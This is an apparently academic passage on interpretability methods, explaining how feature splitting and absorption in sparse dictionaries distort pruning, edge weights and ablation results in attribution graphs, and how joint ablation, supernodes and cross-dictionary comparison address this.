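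Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of it, rather than using a fixed threshold for individual nodes. Splitting still puts a feature at a disadvantage if several of its latents are active on the same prompt. Suppose four latents have 23%, 21%, 19% and 17% of the influence, and ten latents for one split feature have 2% each. The first four add up to 80%, so pruning removes all ten. A single latent with their combined 20% would rank third and stay in the graph.

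The default pruning settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes, with only a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, a looser setting kept 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default kept 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Completeness is roughly the share of the nodes' input that the graph accounts for, so it doesn't show whether the missing share came from many unimportant nodes or from a few important features that had split. Newer work prunes similarly. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) kept the 4,096 most influential latents, then reduced the graph to 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

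A graph small enough for people to read may leave out most of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value. Across their agreement tasks, circuits of fewer than 100 latents and errors explained most of the performance, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. But the circuit they interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, because they raised the threshold for including nodes to keep the labelling manageable.

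### Effects counted twice

Combining dictionaries of different sizes creates the opposite error. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for "starts with L", a large one has a latent for "starts with a lowercase l", and the input is "lemon". Each dictionary reconstructs the whole activation, so each latent contains the full letter direction. Ablating either one lowers the score for "L" by 1. In a graph with both latents, these effects add up to a drop of 2, although the score was only 1 before ablation.

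Ablating both overlapping features makes the error worse. It subtracts their shared letter direction twice, so the score falls to −1 and no word produces the resulting activation. The same duplication occurs in stitching, and using a single dictionary per layer prevents it.

Adding up effects along a path can also count the same effect more than once, even with one dictionary for each layer. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model should answer "Denmark". Using a separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen, each of which activated the next. Ablating any of them could remove much of the same signal. The effects are all real, but they overlap, so adding them up would greatly overstate how much Copenhagen matters.

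### Edges between a parent and its child

A graph that spans several layers may have an edge from "short" in one layer to "starts with S" in a later one. The absorption model shows that this edge can appear even when the language model does nothing between the two layers, so the edge doesn't necessarily represent a step in the language model's reasoning.

In this calculation, also our own, the activation f₁ + f₂ passes unchanged from one layer to the next. The degree of absorption is δ in the earlier dictionary and ε in the later one. The later parent latent reads f₁ − εf₂, so the edge from the earlier child latent has the weight

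(f₁ − εf₂) · (f₂ + δf₁) = δ − ε.

| Source in the earlier layer | Edge to the later parent latent | Edge to the later child latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | 1 − δ | 0 |
| Child latent | δ − ε | 1 |

If both dictionaries absorb to the same degree, there is no edge between the child and the later parent. If δ is 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the edge has a weight of 0.5, and "short" appears to activate "starts with S". If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.6, the weight is −0.5, and "short" appears to suppress "starts with S". Dictionaries differ in what they absorb, so such mismatches are likely.

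Ablating the earlier latent wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the later one would change exactly as the edge predicts. Ameisen and colleagues say that steering experiments are almost certain to confirm a direct edge in their graphs, since the experiment and the edge depend on the same fixed weights. They consider effects further along a path the real test.

An edge of this kind can also be genuine. A model might compute the first letter of "short" from its representation of the word. The representation of the word would then cause the representation of the letter, even though being "short" doesn't cause a word to begin with S. To check, a researcher could remove only f₂ from the earlier activation. If the model computes the letter from the word, the later "starts with S" latent should weaken. If the layers just pass the activation on, that latent should stay the same or get stronger, rising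 from 1 − ε to 1.

Statistical methods for finding edges need this check even more. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) fits edges between latents by sparse regression, which predicts each later latent from a small number of earlier ones. We infer that a regression could connect "short" to "starts with S" because the word always starts with that letter. The paper tests latents by ablating them in the original model, but it removes individual edges only in the fitted linear model, which doesn't show that the language model has those connections.

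### Graphs built from different dictionaries

Comparing graphs of the same behaviour built with different dictionaries can show how much the graphs depend on the dictionary. For the Copenhagen prompt, a cross-layer transcoder reduced the seven-step path to latents in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a loop in the other graph, where latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also has this loop, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

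The researchers also compared transcoders of different sizes. With larger transcoders, less of the influence came from reconstruction errors, although the gains diminished. But a more complete graph wasn't necessarily more faithful. When the researchers disturbed both the original model and its transcoder-based replacement, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and agreement declined in later layers. Larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the changes and much worse at predicting their size. The researchers suspect that the size errors come from how the replacement handles normalisation, so these errors aren't evidence of a problem caused by splitting or absorption.

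Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead varied the size of the units, building circuits from either whole components (attention heads and MLPs) or individual neurons, for six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units as the circuit, then measured the share of these units that recurred in at least half of the examples. With one attribution method, the median share was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. However, ablating one task's components damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, whereas neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks.

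Feature splitting should lead to a similar trade-off, because finer latents are active on fewer examples. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits of latents aren't both consistent and specific either.

Their results also show that dictionaries can be compared only if the attribution method stays the same. Circuits that two methods found for the same task shared 23% of the components that either selected, while circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks shared 56%. Faithfulness also depends on the method. *RelP* (2025) recomputed circuits like those of Marks and colleagues with a new attribution method and got higher faithfulness for neuron circuits and for latent circuits without the attention and MLP errors.

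Some studies compare dictionaries latent by latent without comparing the resulting graphs. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found that, in models trained on chemical structures, over 80% of a smaller dictionary's latents had a close match in a larger one for early layers, but only 55–65% did in other comparisons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Wider transcoders added few latents that appeared in both members of a pair. Retraining a wide transcoder might therefore remove many of the extra nodes in its graph.

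### Ablating related latents together

In the divided-effect calculation, ablating both latents has an effect of 1, whatever the degree of absorption. Joint ablation can also reveal causes that separate ablations miss. Suppose the model answers "S" whenever its reading of f₁ is at least 0.4, and δ is 0.5. Ablating either latent leaves a reading of 0.5, so the answer doesn't change. Ablating both leaves 0, and the model no longer answers "S". A graph built from separate ablations would omit both latents, even though the answer depends on them.

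Marks and colleagues used joint ablation to repair a classifier meant to identify people's professions from their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had mostly learned to predict gender. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 latents in its circuit irrelevant to profession. They ablated those 55 together, so they didn't have to work out how much each one contributed. On balanced data, this raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered accuracy on gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

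Ablating more latents tends to do more damage, so a joint ablation needs a control. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, with the same size and mix of component types. For latents, the control set should also be about as active as the group under test, since ablating inactive latents has no effect.

Joint ablation doesn't isolate the parent feature either. If the output depends on both directions, ablating both latents reduces it by α + β, and the researcher can't tell how much of the reduction came from the letter. Removing f₁ from the whole activation would measure α directly, but requires a reliable estimate of f₁, for example from a probe. Joint ablation is therefore better for showing that a group of latents matters, while removing a direction is better for testing a particular feature.

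### Grouping latents by what they do

Ameisen and colleagues respond to splitting by combining latents into supernodes. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All three activate the same later nodes, because only the D matters for the acronym. The researchers treat them as one node. To compute an edge between two supernodes, they sum the contributions of the latents in the source group and take a weighted average over the latents in the target group.

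Grouping overlapping latents into a supernode deals with divided effects and pruning losses if it is done before pruning. A supernode containing the "starts with S" and "short" latents has a total effect of 1 for every value of δ. But it needs a label such as "information about the letter S", since neither original label describes what the two latents share. Like any coarse variable, the group may also be right for only one output.

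Comparing supernodes at the same steering strength can be misleading because the number of latents in a supernode affects the result. In the acronym graph, one supernode contained six latents and another only one. Reversing the sign of the single latent had little effect on the answer, partly because it acted through another supernode, and the researchers had to steer it five times as strongly to see an effect.

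Researchers grouped the features by hand, after finding that clustering by decoder direction or by connections couldn't produce all the groups they needed. They acknowledge that manual grouping is slow and probably loses information. It also makes prompts hard to compare, because a different subset of the group may be active each time.

Other papers have automated the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups latents by their behaviour on additional prompts. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives descriptions of the latents to a language model, which sorts them into groups. On two-step questions about capitals, this second method recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

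Absorption is harder for both methods to handle. The description "short" doesn't refer to the letter S, so it gives no basis for grouping that latent with "starts with S". The two latents also fire on different words, so their behaviour across prompts differs. Grouping latents by their shared effects on later nodes is more promising, especially if the researcher measures those effects after removing whatever is specific to each word.

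### Comparing results across dictionaries

Rebuilding the graph with another dictionary tests whether a result depends on how the first dictionary divided the features. It makes sense to compare groups and directions as well as individual latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that many latents rarely reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder from different starting values, but that they lie in regions of the activation space that do reappear. Pooling the latents most likely to recur and then briefly training further produced more stable dictionaries without worsening reconstruction.

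*CircuitSteer* (2026) found a similar difference without changing the dictionary. It built circuits for toxic text and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, each from two random selections of examples. The two toxic-text circuits shared 77% of their edges, but the average directions calculated from their latents had a cosine similarity of 0.90. For sycophancy, the figures were 58% and 0.97. These directions are useful for steering, but their stability doesn't show that any particular edge is correct.

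Agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that a result is correct, because training favours absorption and several dictionaries may contain the same error. A result that holds under a different sparsity or autoencoder design is more convincing than one that holds only under a different random seed.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to decide what such evidence supports by distinguishing associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened on a particular input. An ablation supports a claim about how that intervention changes the output on the prompts tested, but it doesn't establish that the model carries out the behaviour only in the ablated circuit.

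A quantity is called identifiable, up to a set of hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish, if it has the same value for every hypothesis in that set and different values for other sets. Dictionaries that differ only in δ reconstruct the same activations equally well. Ablating both latents has the same effect in all of these dictionaries, so that effect can support a claim about the network. The share of the effect attributed to each latent varies with δ, so it supports only a claim about one dictionary.

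*Position* proposes that papers state whether a claim is causal, how the evidence identifies the cause and which assumptions this requires. It also proposes that they test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. An audit of ten interpretability papers found none with a section on these assumptions. For a graph of latents, one assumption to test is that the dictionary has divided overlapping features as the labels suggest. If the effect moves from "starts with S" to "short" under another dictionary, the researcher can still report the combined effect and how each dictionary divided it.
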